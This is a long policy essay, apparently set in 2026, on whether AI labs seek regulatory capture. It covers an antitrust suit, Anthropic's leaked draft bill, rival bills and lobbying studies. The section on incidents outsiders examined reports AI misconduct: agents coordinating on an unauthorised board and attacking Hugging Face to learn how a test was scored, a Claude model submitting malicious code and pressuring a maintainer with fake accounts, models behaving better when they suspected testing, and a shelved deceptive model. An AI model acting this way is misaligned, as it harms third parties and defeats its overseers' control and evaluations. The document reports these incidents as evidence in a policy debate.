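*Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a conservative opinion piece in The Patriot Post, made the cartel charge more bluntly, telling the labs to stop pretending they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". From the other side of politics, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse" and offered their own plan for structuring safety talks. Their charge of insincerity concerns the need for a legal remedy, not the danger. Altman's reply gives it some support,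 because if OpenAI could begin without an exemption, at least some of the useful cooperation didn't require one.

### Buist v. Anthropic

The four subscribers filed their complaint in the federal court for the Northern District of California on 18 September. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other subscribers across the country. Stan (2026) explained in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* accuse the four companies of a "horizontal" agreement, one between direct competitors, to improve their products more slowly. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. The plaintiffs want a jury trial, an injunction, and triple damages.

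The complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. It cites Amodei's essay as the offer, the other executives' replies as the acceptance, and a 15 September statement by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, as the confirmation. Lehane said that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs also treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as proof of intent.

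Lehane's statement is the plaintiffs' best evidence because it describes joint work, not just similar opinions. But it doesn't specify what the companies were working on. Sharing methods for containing an agent would do subscribers little harm and is very different from agreeing to delay a product. Altman's reply also supports a more innocent reading than the complaint's, since he may have meant that OpenAI could start on the parts of the plan that were already legal.

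The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to the labs asking Congress for rules or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, even warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. The lawsuit therefore does not support the claim of *insincerity*. It is relevant to *advantage*, because the plaintiffs try to show that the companies gain at their customers' expense. It is also relevant to a kind of *intent*, though intending to coordinate is not the same as intending to profit.

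No ruling in the case had been reported by early December 2026. Even a victory for the plaintiffs would not prove regulatory capture, because their argument depends on the government not having approved the agreement.

### Whether the labs should get an exemption

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. They automatically condemn a few kinds, including some agreements to limit output, whatever the reasons for them. Lawfare warned that an agreement to pause AI development might be one of these. A credible pause needs rules about what starts it, what ends it and who decides. The more precise those rules are, the more the pause looks like competitors agreeing on when to release products. A vague agreement would be legally safer but less likely to prevent a catastrophe.

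Ten months before Amodei's essay, Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action might deter labs from joint safety testing and information sharing, even when these were clearly beneficial. He looked for ways to allow such work while keeping the core principles of competition law. The labs therefore did not invent the idea of a waiver to justify a cartel.

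When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about an exemption for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of those who answered opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators. With guidance, the labs could know which conversations are legal, and courts would keep their power to punish a cartel. Senator Josh Hawley, who had worried about capture at Altman's 2023 hearing, said there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate free of antitrust law. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation altogether. An American waiver would not settle the matter abroad. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that there is nobody in Europe to ask for one.

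Amodei's open request for a waiver is weak evidence against a plan to collude. It gave officials the chance to examine the agreement and refuse it, but companies seeking favours from the state often have to ask publicly. The terms of a waiver would be more informative. A lab would give up most of what a cartel needs if it accepted a waiver that let officials attend the talks, required published minutes and excluded discussion of prices and release dates. A lab that insisted on private talks about release schedules would deserve much more suspicion.

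### Whether alarm sells shares

Some critics think the labs simply wanted to make AI look powerful so they could sell shares at a higher price. That would be insincere, but it would not be regulatory capture, because the strategy would work even if no government passed a law.

The dates are consistent with that claim. Anthropic filed a draft of its share offering with the US securities regulator in early June 2026, according to The Decoder. On 9 September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and his colleague Evan Hubinger publicly backed the warning. Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. Stoller, writing between the resignation and the essay, expected Anthropic to go public within about six weeks at a value of several trillion dollars, and the company listed in November.

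But the dates also fit other explanations. The Hugging Face break-in happened in July and the evaluator METR published its investigation on 26 August, so someone sincerely worried by those events might have spoken up in September. Amodei then published Part 2 on 30 November, after the listing. Shareholders and employees still care about the share price after a company lists, but the sale itself can't have been the reason for Part 2.

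The argument also depends on investors who would pay more because they accepted that the models were powerful and ignored the rest of the warning. There may be many such investors, but one who took Amodei at his word would expect slower product releases, stricter laws and some chance of a disaster for which Anthropic might be liable. A company that only wanted to advertise its power could have published its models' achievements in science and mathematics without proposing to slow down.

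OpenAI's behaviour is also hard to reconcile with the theory. If alarm about AI helps sell shares, September 2026 was an excellent time to go public. Instead, Altman said that doing so then would be "ill-advised", and the company put off its offering for the year while it continued its safety work. It may have had financial reasons it did not mention. Karpf complained that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public", which is a fair point about Amodei's priorities. By the same test, Altman does better, since he did delay, though Karpf trusts him less.

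### Incidents that outsiders examined

By the autumn of 2026, the alarm was based on events that people outside the labs had investigated, as well as on executives' predictions. A sceptic could reasonably have ignored it if the predictions had been its only basis.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been learning how the test was scored, more than stealing the answers.

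METR has a stake in the matter. Amodei's plan would increase demand for its work, since he named it as an example of the evaluators he wanted inside every lab. The foundation that Bass identified as METR's main funder also holds Anthropic shares. Karpf quoted the writer SE Gyges, who argued that METR has too few staff and too little authority to be a real check on Anthropic. These are good reasons to want a second investigator, but weaker reasons to doubt that the attack happened, because it hit another organisation's computers and embarrassed the lab whose agents were responsible.

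The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had less to gain from the alarm. In a test it ran in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person unconnected to the test. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often said such an attack would be harmful. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) also found that newer Claude models attacked less but more often said they were being tested, so they may have behaved better partly because they were being tested.

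The institute had given the model internet access and switched off the model's safeguards against cyberattacks, so ordinary users would not have used the same system. The institute said no harm resulted. An institute set up to study AI's risks also has some interest in finding them, but it doesn't sell AI. Anthropic accepted the finding and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026) listed similar incidents at other labs: Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems during security tests, Claude models reached the live systems of three organisations, and a Meta model breached an outside service, which Meta blamed on a badly configured test. Meta's case is useful evidence because Zuckerberg did not want a joint slowdown, so the company had no reason to stage an incident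 that would help justify the alleged cartel.

These investigations bear mainly on *insincerity*, since they describe real events that could frighten an executive. They also bear on *outcome*, because they are evidence about the size of the danger that does not come from a lab's lobbyists. They are not evidence about who would profit from a slowdown, and they don't establish the worst predictions. Amodei acknowledged that nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and that the economic damage was minimal. The escalation from that attack to a swarm that takes over the internet within a year is his own forecast.

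### What slowing down cost OpenAI

OpenAI has also slowed down without waiting for its rivals. Altman said in July that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. On 18 August, the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

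At the end of September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

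These decisions are evidence of sincerity because a pause leaves very expensive computers and staff with less to do while competitors keep working. The size of that loss is uncertain, and OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. Customers may not want a deceptive model, and another break-in could have brought lawsuits and new restrictions. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

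The pauses are stronger evidence against the cartel theory. A lab gains from a truce only if its rivals slow down too. Slowing down alone is the worst result in the invented example above, so a cartel member would try to avoid it. OpenAI might have paused to encourage the others, or because it had lost control of its own agents and had little choice. Neither explanation requires a secret agreement, and the second would be a better reason for concern about AI than anything in Amodei's essay.

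## Anthropic's draft federal bill of October 2026

Anthropic privately showed congressional offices a draft federal AI law while the labs were publicly discussing a slowdown. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026. Four months earlier, Anthropic had publicly described the law it wanted, so readers could compare that description with the draft.

### The June essay

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if badly made. He wanted a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration. A frontier model would have to pass technical tests and audits, and the government could block or reverse its release if it failed.

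The tests would apply to every model above a compute threshold and cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Either a government agency or private organisations "authorized and inspected by the government" could carry them out. The government could then block a model "in light of third-party assessment", but only over one of the four dangers and with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Alongside the essay, Anthropic published a legislative proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, and promised substantial money to support it.

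Critics on the right thought this went too far. Fortune reported that in August Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Amodei said he favoured rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks. When the draft bill leaked two months later, most of the anger came from people who thought it was too weak.

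### Which developers and dangers the draft covered

The draft was 37 pages long and unfinished. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it never mentioned Anthropic, left its findings section empty and offered three possible titles. Each page was marked as last edited on 29 September. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, soon confirmed that the company had shared the text with a few congressional offices.

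The draft defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^25 operations, including any later fine-tuning, which is a tenth of SB 53's threshold. At the growth rate in training compute that Epoch AI reported in 2024, a developer would cross the lower threshold about 20 months before the higher one. But the draft also had a revenue test of $500 million, the same as SB 53's, and put its main duties on the biggest labs. They would have to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents within days, and pay outside evaluators to examine their models every 180 days.

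The Commerce Department would be the regulator. It could try to stop a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) also reported. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) added that the risk had to be foreseeable and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft did not let the department block a model over automated AI research, the fourth danger in Amodei's essay, but dealt with that danger in other parts.

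Cimino defended the harm threshold by saying that Anthropic had taken it directly from California law. But SB 53 uses those figures to determine which risks a company must assess and disclose. The draft used them to determine when the government could stop a model, where a high threshold matters much more. The July attack on Hugging Face fell far below the threshold, so under the draft Commerce could not have blocked OpenAI's model without showing that something much worse was about to happen.

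The writer Zvi Mowshowitz made a related point in his answer to Cimino, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). He accepted that the thresholds had always been a compromise between industry and people worried about AI, but thought the compromise was out of date because the balance of power had changed and Hugging Face now provided a real example. Cimino partly agreed, saying that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" and that the draft left companies' liability and the government's other powers in place.

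### Evaluators who certify themselves

Evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department, but they could certify their own qualifications. A lab could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours.

The draft differs most clearly from the June essay on oversight of private evaluators, which Amodei had wanted the government to authorise and inspect. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) makes this one of its main objections. It quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who expected evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

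The payment rule doesn't solve this problem. A lab could pay a strict evaluator in full, then hire a more lenient one for the next review 180 days later, and other evaluators would notice. Mowshowitz thought this would weaken the rest of the bill too, because the evaluator the lab had picked would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the lab.

Cimino replied that Anthropic wanted states to keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators, and would change the draft to make that clearer. State standards would be better than none, but unlike a federal standard for evaluators, they would create some of the patchwork that Anthropic says it wants to avoid.

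### How the government could block a model

To have a model suspended, the Commerce Department would first have to prepare a detailed case that it was dangerous, separate from anything an evaluator had said. Commerce would then petition a federal court in Washington, the only court that could hear the case. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to either Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. If Commerce won, the court could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

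The FAA, Amodei's model for a regulator, can ground an aircraft by its own order and defend the decision in court afterwards.

Nathan Calvin of Encode said the bill made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it told the judge to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. A judge would not ignore the danger, since Commerce would have to prove it to get an order, but the instruction would favour the lab in a close case. Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than under existing law, because it stopped state courts and legislatures from suspending models on grounds of catastrophic risk.

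Cimino replied that halting a model is a substantial power that needs protection against abuse. He compared the procedure to how courts handle urgent dangers from chemicals or in workplaces, but accepted that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". Mowshowitz rejected the comparison, arguing that chemical and workplace dangers are usually limited, whereas a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He added that even under the workplace safety law, the government can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and the lab to be able to challenge the decision quickly in court.

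Amodei made a better argument for using the courts in a long post on X in early December, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 published in translation in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He wrote that an agency free to block any model it likes is under no pressure to develop a rigorous process and may approve too much. He wrote that an agency that has to justify itself to a court tends to be more careful and, in practice, stricter, even though the procedure sounds lenient.

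That may be true of some agencies, and it supports making Commerce explain itself to a judge, as Mowshowitz's proposal would also do. But it doesn't justify keeping the model available while the judge decides. A high burden of proof could make Commerce careful, but it could also make Commerce give up, a risk Amodei didn't mention. Officials who lose a case against a large AI company look foolish, while officials who never bring one attract little notice until something goes wrong.

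### Overriding state laws

The draft would have stopped states from making their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and the evaluation of AI developers. According to Hashim, it would have overridden SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, all three of which Anthropic had helped pass. States would have kept their laws on subjects such as child safety, privacy and civil rights, and Cimino said they would also have kept their whistleblower laws and common law on liability.

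The draft added outside evaluations and a way to stop a release, though both were imperfect, so replacing SB 53 with it would not have simply weakened regulation. Losing the stronger laws that Hashim thought states were about to pass would have mattered more than losing SB 53. The draft also gave Commerce no power to set standards for evaluators or to define a safe model later, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules if they proved too weak.

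Hashim found this indefensible in a bill from Anthropic, whose co-founder Jack Clark had recently said that AI might be able to improve itself without human help by 2027. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, said that if Congress was going to override many state laws, the least it could do was "create a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time".

Cimino answered that since 2024 Anthropic had said Congress should override state AI safety laws only narrowly, and only in return for a "very strong federal standard". He pointed to nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices as areas where federal law already does this. He added that some members of Congress would not vote for an AI law unless it limited regulation somewhere. Mowshowitz did not accept that the draft contained the very strong standard Anthropic had set as a condition for preemption, and he was right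 at least on evaluators and blocking.

### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had already proposed the same trade on 23 July, when he introduced the FRONTIER Act with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the bill would require independent audits and incident reports, with duties that varied by developer size, and would set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules.

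FRONTIER came from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). In June, LawAI called that proposal the best attempt yet at a federal framework for frontier AI, but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. Anthropic therefore had several months' notice of two of the main objections to its draft.

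Hashim thought the draft was better than FRONTIER on lab security, models escaping control and automated AI research. But he thought these gains were much smaller than the losses, because FRONTIER set standards and licensing requirements for evaluators and did not stop state courts from suspending a dangerous model.

By early December Congress had stronger proposals to consider. Trahan had revised FRONTIER, but Obernolte had not formally backed the new version. Senator Adam Schiff had proposed the MONITOR Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs had announced an outline of it on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The table draws on the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

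| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who evaluates models | Private evaluators that certify themselves | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the labs |
| Main requirement | Evaluation every 180 days | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards |
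| Who can block a model | A court, if Commerce persuades it | The government | The government | The Commerce Secretary |
| Stronger state safety laws | Overrides many of them | Keeps them | Keeps them | Keeps them |

SAFE AI would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people, and would let the government limit how fast a lab's models improve. Its own weakness is that most of its measures would not start for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

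None of the three is law. They also appeared after the midterm elections, in which Democrats won control of Congress, so it would be unfair to criticise Anthropic for failing to match them in September. It is fairer to compare Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act of July, which was already public and had Republican support. The draft was weaker than that bill on the two points that matter most for stopping a dangerous model.

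### Anthropic's retreat

Anthropic quickly agreed to revise the draft's wording on preemption. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reported on 20 October that Cimino had called the wording "not precise enough". He also said the draft had never contained everything the company wanted. Amodei's ideas about pacing AI development, for example, were so new that his colleagues were still working out whether they could turn them into law.

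Mowshowitz understood that a draft for Congress is not a wish list, but he was troubled that Anthropic had offered this one as a starting point, because legislators tend to bargain down from a company's first request. If the lab best known for supporting regulation opens with a compromise, legislators may treat it as the most anyone could reasonably demand.

In his December post, Amodei went further than Cimino. He said the team should not have made the text look like a complete bill, that its preemption was too broad, and that he was responsible for both mistakes. He also said he had never read the text, whereas he had spent hours a day for several weeks studying SB 1047. By his account, congressional offices had asked to see the Advanced AI Framework in legislative language, and his team had quickly drafted a version of one part of a much longer project.

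The blanks and the three alternative titles fit this account. But the offices that received the draft could not have known that Amodei had not read it, and some might have copied its language into a real bill. His claim that Anthropic had always advocated exactly what it published is also hard to accept, because the essay said the government should authorise and inspect private evaluators, while the draft let them certify themselves.

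No revised text had become public by early December. Amodei was unsure whether Anthropic would write another draft, and thought an informal framework might be more useful to members of Congress writing their own bills. He did change the company's position on preemption, saying federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed.

### Which kind of capture the draft fits

The draft is poor evidence for entry-barrier capture. Its revenue test exempted small companies from the main duties, and it required no licence to train or release a model. Its rules for evaluators were also weak, so a challenger could have looked for the cheapest one on the market. A lab that wanted to burden its challengers would have asked for a short list of expensive, government-approved evaluators. The low compute threshold is the only feature that might have covered more challengers, but the revenue test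 removed much of its effect.

Corrosive capture fits much better. It predicts that a lab will ask for evaluators with few standards, a high burden of proof for the regulator, and relief from state laws that might become stricter, and the draft had all three. The case is stronger because of how the draft differed from Amodei's essay, which asked for both strong outside testing and protection against arbitrary decisions. The draft gave labs plenty of protection, but its testing was weaker than he had proposed.

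Amodei rejects the accusation of regulatory capture. In his December post, he said he had read public choice theory, the branch of economics that includes Stigler's work on regulation, while studying SB 1047. He had concluded that capture is real in some industries but that critics' application of it to AI makes almost no sense. That is a reasonable reply to people who say Anthropic wants to shut out start-ups, but it does not address the possibility that a company can call for strong regulation and then write weak rules.

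There are still two reasons not to call the draft capture. Congress has not passed it, so it has not shifted any rule away from the public interest. Its effect would also have depended on what Congress would otherwise have done. If the alternative was no federal law, the draft would have given the government information about frontier models and a way to stop some of them, but it would have weakened state laws. If the alternative was FRONTIER or something stricter, the draft would have made the rules worse. Hashim believed that Congress was ready to do more, and feared that passing Anthropic's bill would use up the opportunity. The three December proposals suggest that some members would support doing more, but not yet that Congress would pass it.

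### Protection from arbitrary orders

Hashim did not think greed was the main explanation. He wrote that the bill clearly came from a company that had been targeted by a "capricious executive branch" and wanted to protect itself. He quoted Mowshowitz, who thought Anthropic was "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about whether it could enforce rules on everyone.

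The bill's blocking procedure looks like a response to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and the June order against Claude Fable 5, which gave the company good reason to fear government action. A judge would have to examine the evidence afresh, officials would have to consider the harm to the developer, and no other agency could act alone. The last edit to the draft came four days after an appeals court upheld one of the Pentagon's measures against the company, although Anthropic may have written these clauses much earlier.

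However, the draft might not have protected Anthropic from another order like the one in June, when the government used export controls against Fable 5. Cimino said the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers. If he was right, a hostile administration could still have taken a model off the market quickly, while Commerce would have needed a court's permission to act on safety grounds. Mowshowitz saw the June order as proof that the government already blocks models before arguing its case, "in a terrible ad hoc fashion". He wanted a formal version of that power, with a quick route to court.

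Fear of the government also explains some parts of the draft better than others. It might explain why Commerce could not license evaluators, since a hostile department could approve only those willing to do what it wanted. But Congress could give licensing to a more independent body, and a lab afraid of political attacks should want evaluators whose approval would carry weight with a judge. Fear of the government explains preemption least well, because the federal government, not the states, had punished Anthropic. Cimino's explanation, that some members of Congress insisted on preemption, is more convincing.

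Self-protection therefore explains the blocking procedure at least as well as corrosive capture does, but it does not explain the whole draft. The distinction between the two matters for judging Anthropic's motives, but it would have mattered less to the public, because a procedure designed to protect careful labs from unfair orders would also have protected careless labs from orders they deserved.

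Anthropic's response to the SAFE AI bill may soon provide better evidence of its motives. Amodei said in December that Anthropic would support state and federal bills, or seek to amend them, according to how well they matched the principles in his second essay on pacing. SAFE AI already contains most of those principles. It also lets the Commerce Secretary block a release, a kind of power Amodei wants a court to check. If Anthropic supports the rest of the bill and asks only for quick judicial review, that would be consistent with a fear of arbitrary orders. If it also tries to weaken the evaluators or restore broad preemption, it will be much harder to believe that this fear explains its position.

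## What studies of AI lobbying have found

People arguing about regulatory capture can pick whichever well-known episodes suit their side, such as OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels, the fight over SB 1047 or Anthropic's draft bill. A few researchers have gathered larger samples, including interviews with policy experts and thousands of comments sent to federal agencies. Their work shows more about how much access AI companies have than about what the companies gained from it.

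### Access to officials

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* cites a count by the campaign group Public Citizen, which found that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 per cent in 2023 and that industry had hired 85 per cent of them. In Brussels that year, 77 per cent of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI were with industry. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) reports that the number of companies lobbying on AI more than doubled between 2022 and 2024.

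These counts show unequal access, but not what anyone asked for. American disclosure reports also leave this out, since a company has to state its total spending and the bills it discussed, but not whether it wanted a bill strengthened, weakened or dropped. Two labs that each spent a million dollars lobbying on a licensing law, one for it and one against, could file almost identical reports. The counts also combine frontier labs with every other company that hired someone to lobby on AI.

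In January and February 2024, Kevin Wei and three colleagues, whose paper cites Public Citizen, held 17 interviews with experts who observe the lobbying closely. The experts included a congressional staffer, a former staffer, academics, think-tank researchers and grantmakers. The team did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. They showed the experts a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most.

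| Channel | What it means | Interviews that raised it (of 17) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners and other direct lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money, computing power or jobs | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts, or releasing only helpful ones | 9 |
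| Status | Relying on technical or social prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Giving money or favours to politicians | 4 |

Agenda-setting is the channel closest to the capture accusation, since a lab that warns of extinction may change what legislators worry about. One expert said that companies hold workshops for officials to frame which harms from AI matter. But in most of the paper's examples, companies argued against regulation or played down the risks. They told officials that regulation would let China win the AI race, or that safety and innovation were in conflict. Another expert described executives who assured officials that the engineers who build AI understand it and so aren't afraid of it.

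Seventeen interviews are a small sample, and Wei and colleagues did not choose the experts at random. Showing the experts a list of channels may also have prompted some of their answers. RAND paid for the work with gifts from its supporters. It has also received large grants from Open Philanthropy, so a critic of Open Philanthropy's network could reasonably want a second study from somebody else.

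### The arguments companies made

If the industry relied mainly on fear, its representatives should have emphasised catastrophe when they testified to Congress. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, beginning with the one at which Altman proposed a licence. Leach marked passages of up to six lines in 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses and grouped them into themes.

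Three themes dominated. Industry witnesses said that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop its development, and that American companies were building it in line with American values, which called for light regulation. Extinction was not a dominant theme. An Nvidia executive told senators that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image.

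Leach's best evidence of influence is that senators dropped the witnesses' caveats. Altman had said that OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure cancer but could not do so yet. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". But he could have picked up that hope almost anywhere, and people outside the companies were optimistic too. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley professor who had signed the extinction statement, estimated that human-level AI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion.

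Leach's themes do not include extinction, but this is only weak evidence that the labs did not use it as an argument. She was looking for shared understandings, so she could have left out a disputed claim however often people made it, and people at the first hearing did talk about AI killing everyone. She also leans towards finding industry dominance. She classes Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio as partly from the technology industry, and writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider limiting the companies' power, although Altman had just proposed an agency that could take away their licences.

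Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, studied 100 news reports. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from bribery to sponsoring conferences, and two researchers then marked which ones appeared in each report. Members of the team had collected 25 of the reports themselves. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, between October 2023 and March 2025.

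The study counted 249 instances of the mechanisms. It also found a narrative used to justify capture in 49 articles. The most common narrative, in 16 per cent of all articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Complaints about red tape came next, at 15 per cent, followed by appeals to the national interest. The first two are arguments for lighter rules, and the third often is.

This is a poor test of whether companies exaggerate danger, because the list has an entry for playing down risks but none for playing them up. A researcher might have marked an executive's prediction of extinction as hype, grouping it with boasts about products.

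There are other reasons to treat the numbers with caution. The two readers of each article initially chose exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of 100 cases and had none in common in 35, though they settled their differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues also counted companies' breaches of copyright and privacy law as mechanisms of capture. This goes well beyond the definition that Carpenter and Moss use, since a company can break a law without changing how it is written or applied. The researchers say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

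The researchers found lobbying in 40 per cent of the articles they had collected, but in only 3 per cent of the Reuters reports. This difference is a good argument for systematic samples. People who save examples of capture collect a disproportionate number of stories about lobbying, and somebody who saved examples of executives predicting doom would presumably overestimate how common those predictions are.

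### Evidence sent to federal agencies

Companies might also influence regulators by supplying most of the facts. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls this "information capture", in which well-funded participants gain an advantage over everyone else by submitting large amounts of technical material. American agencies generally have to publish proposed rules, invite public comments and consider them, so those comments are a natural place to look for information capture.

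Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, gathered 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information that ten federal agencies had issued about AI. They removed very short comments and copies from mass campaigns, which left 2,664. They then used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, after testing the method on comments they had annotated by hand.

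The table compares each group with businesses, for comments of equal length. A figure of 2 means twice as many citations as a business would make.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.2* |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8* |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1* | 3.3 |
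| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

\* Not a statistically significant difference from businesses.

Businesses cited fewer sources than every group except individuals, and most of the sources they cited were websites. Information capture would look like the opposite. Tran and colleagues found "little support" for the idea that companies achieve it through public comments alone. They also note that companies that call for evidence-based policy supplied rather little evidence. Trade associations cited legal sources far more often than businesses did, so some companies may leave the legal argument to the associations that represent them.

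Businesses were not unusual in citing their own work, either. Of the 779 commenters in that part of the analysis, 38 made 55 per cent of all self-citations. Ten of the 38 were businesses and 13 were civil society groups.

The number of footnotes does not measure influence, however, because a company whose chief executive can call the head of an agency has little need for footnotes. Tran and colleagues could not test whether comments changed any rules, because many of the proposals have not yet led to rules. Earlier research on other subjects is mixed. Susan Webb Yackee and co-authors found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules and found that when agencies referred to a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time.

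Comments also don't show what companies chose to leave out. Several experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that companies exploit knowing more about their systems than officials do, usually by withholding information. One complained that OpenAI had published much less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Withholding facts from an agency may make it more dependent on a lab than overloading it with them would.

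### Safety as an argument for rules and against them

Two papers from 2025 make nearly opposite cases about how companies could exploit concern for safety. One, by Metcalf in *AI & Society* (summarised by Longterm Wiki), argues that AI safety regulation is especially vulnerable to capture because powerful established companies can use safety rules for economic or political advantage. This is close to the original accusation, but it concerns what could happen to safety rules and does not depend on anybody lying about the danger.

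Dickinson gives a general reason to expect this kind of lobbying, drawn from the economist Mancur Olson. A badly designed technology rule may be worth a great deal to each of a few large companies, while its cost to each member of the public is too small to be worth fighting over. As a result, only the companies organise. But the same logic applies when the companies would profit from having no rule, so it doesn't show whether they will lobby for or against one.

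Yew and Judge think AI safety techniques work against binding rules. They build on a 2003 article by Tim Wu, which described how the makers of file-sharing software designed it to get around copyright law. Wu distinguished technology that helps a firm avoid a law from efforts to change the law, such as lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that AI safety techniques can help firms do both.

- A lab publishes a policy that promises certain safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of capability.
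- The lab describes the tests as rigorous, so the voluntary policy looks like adequate protection.
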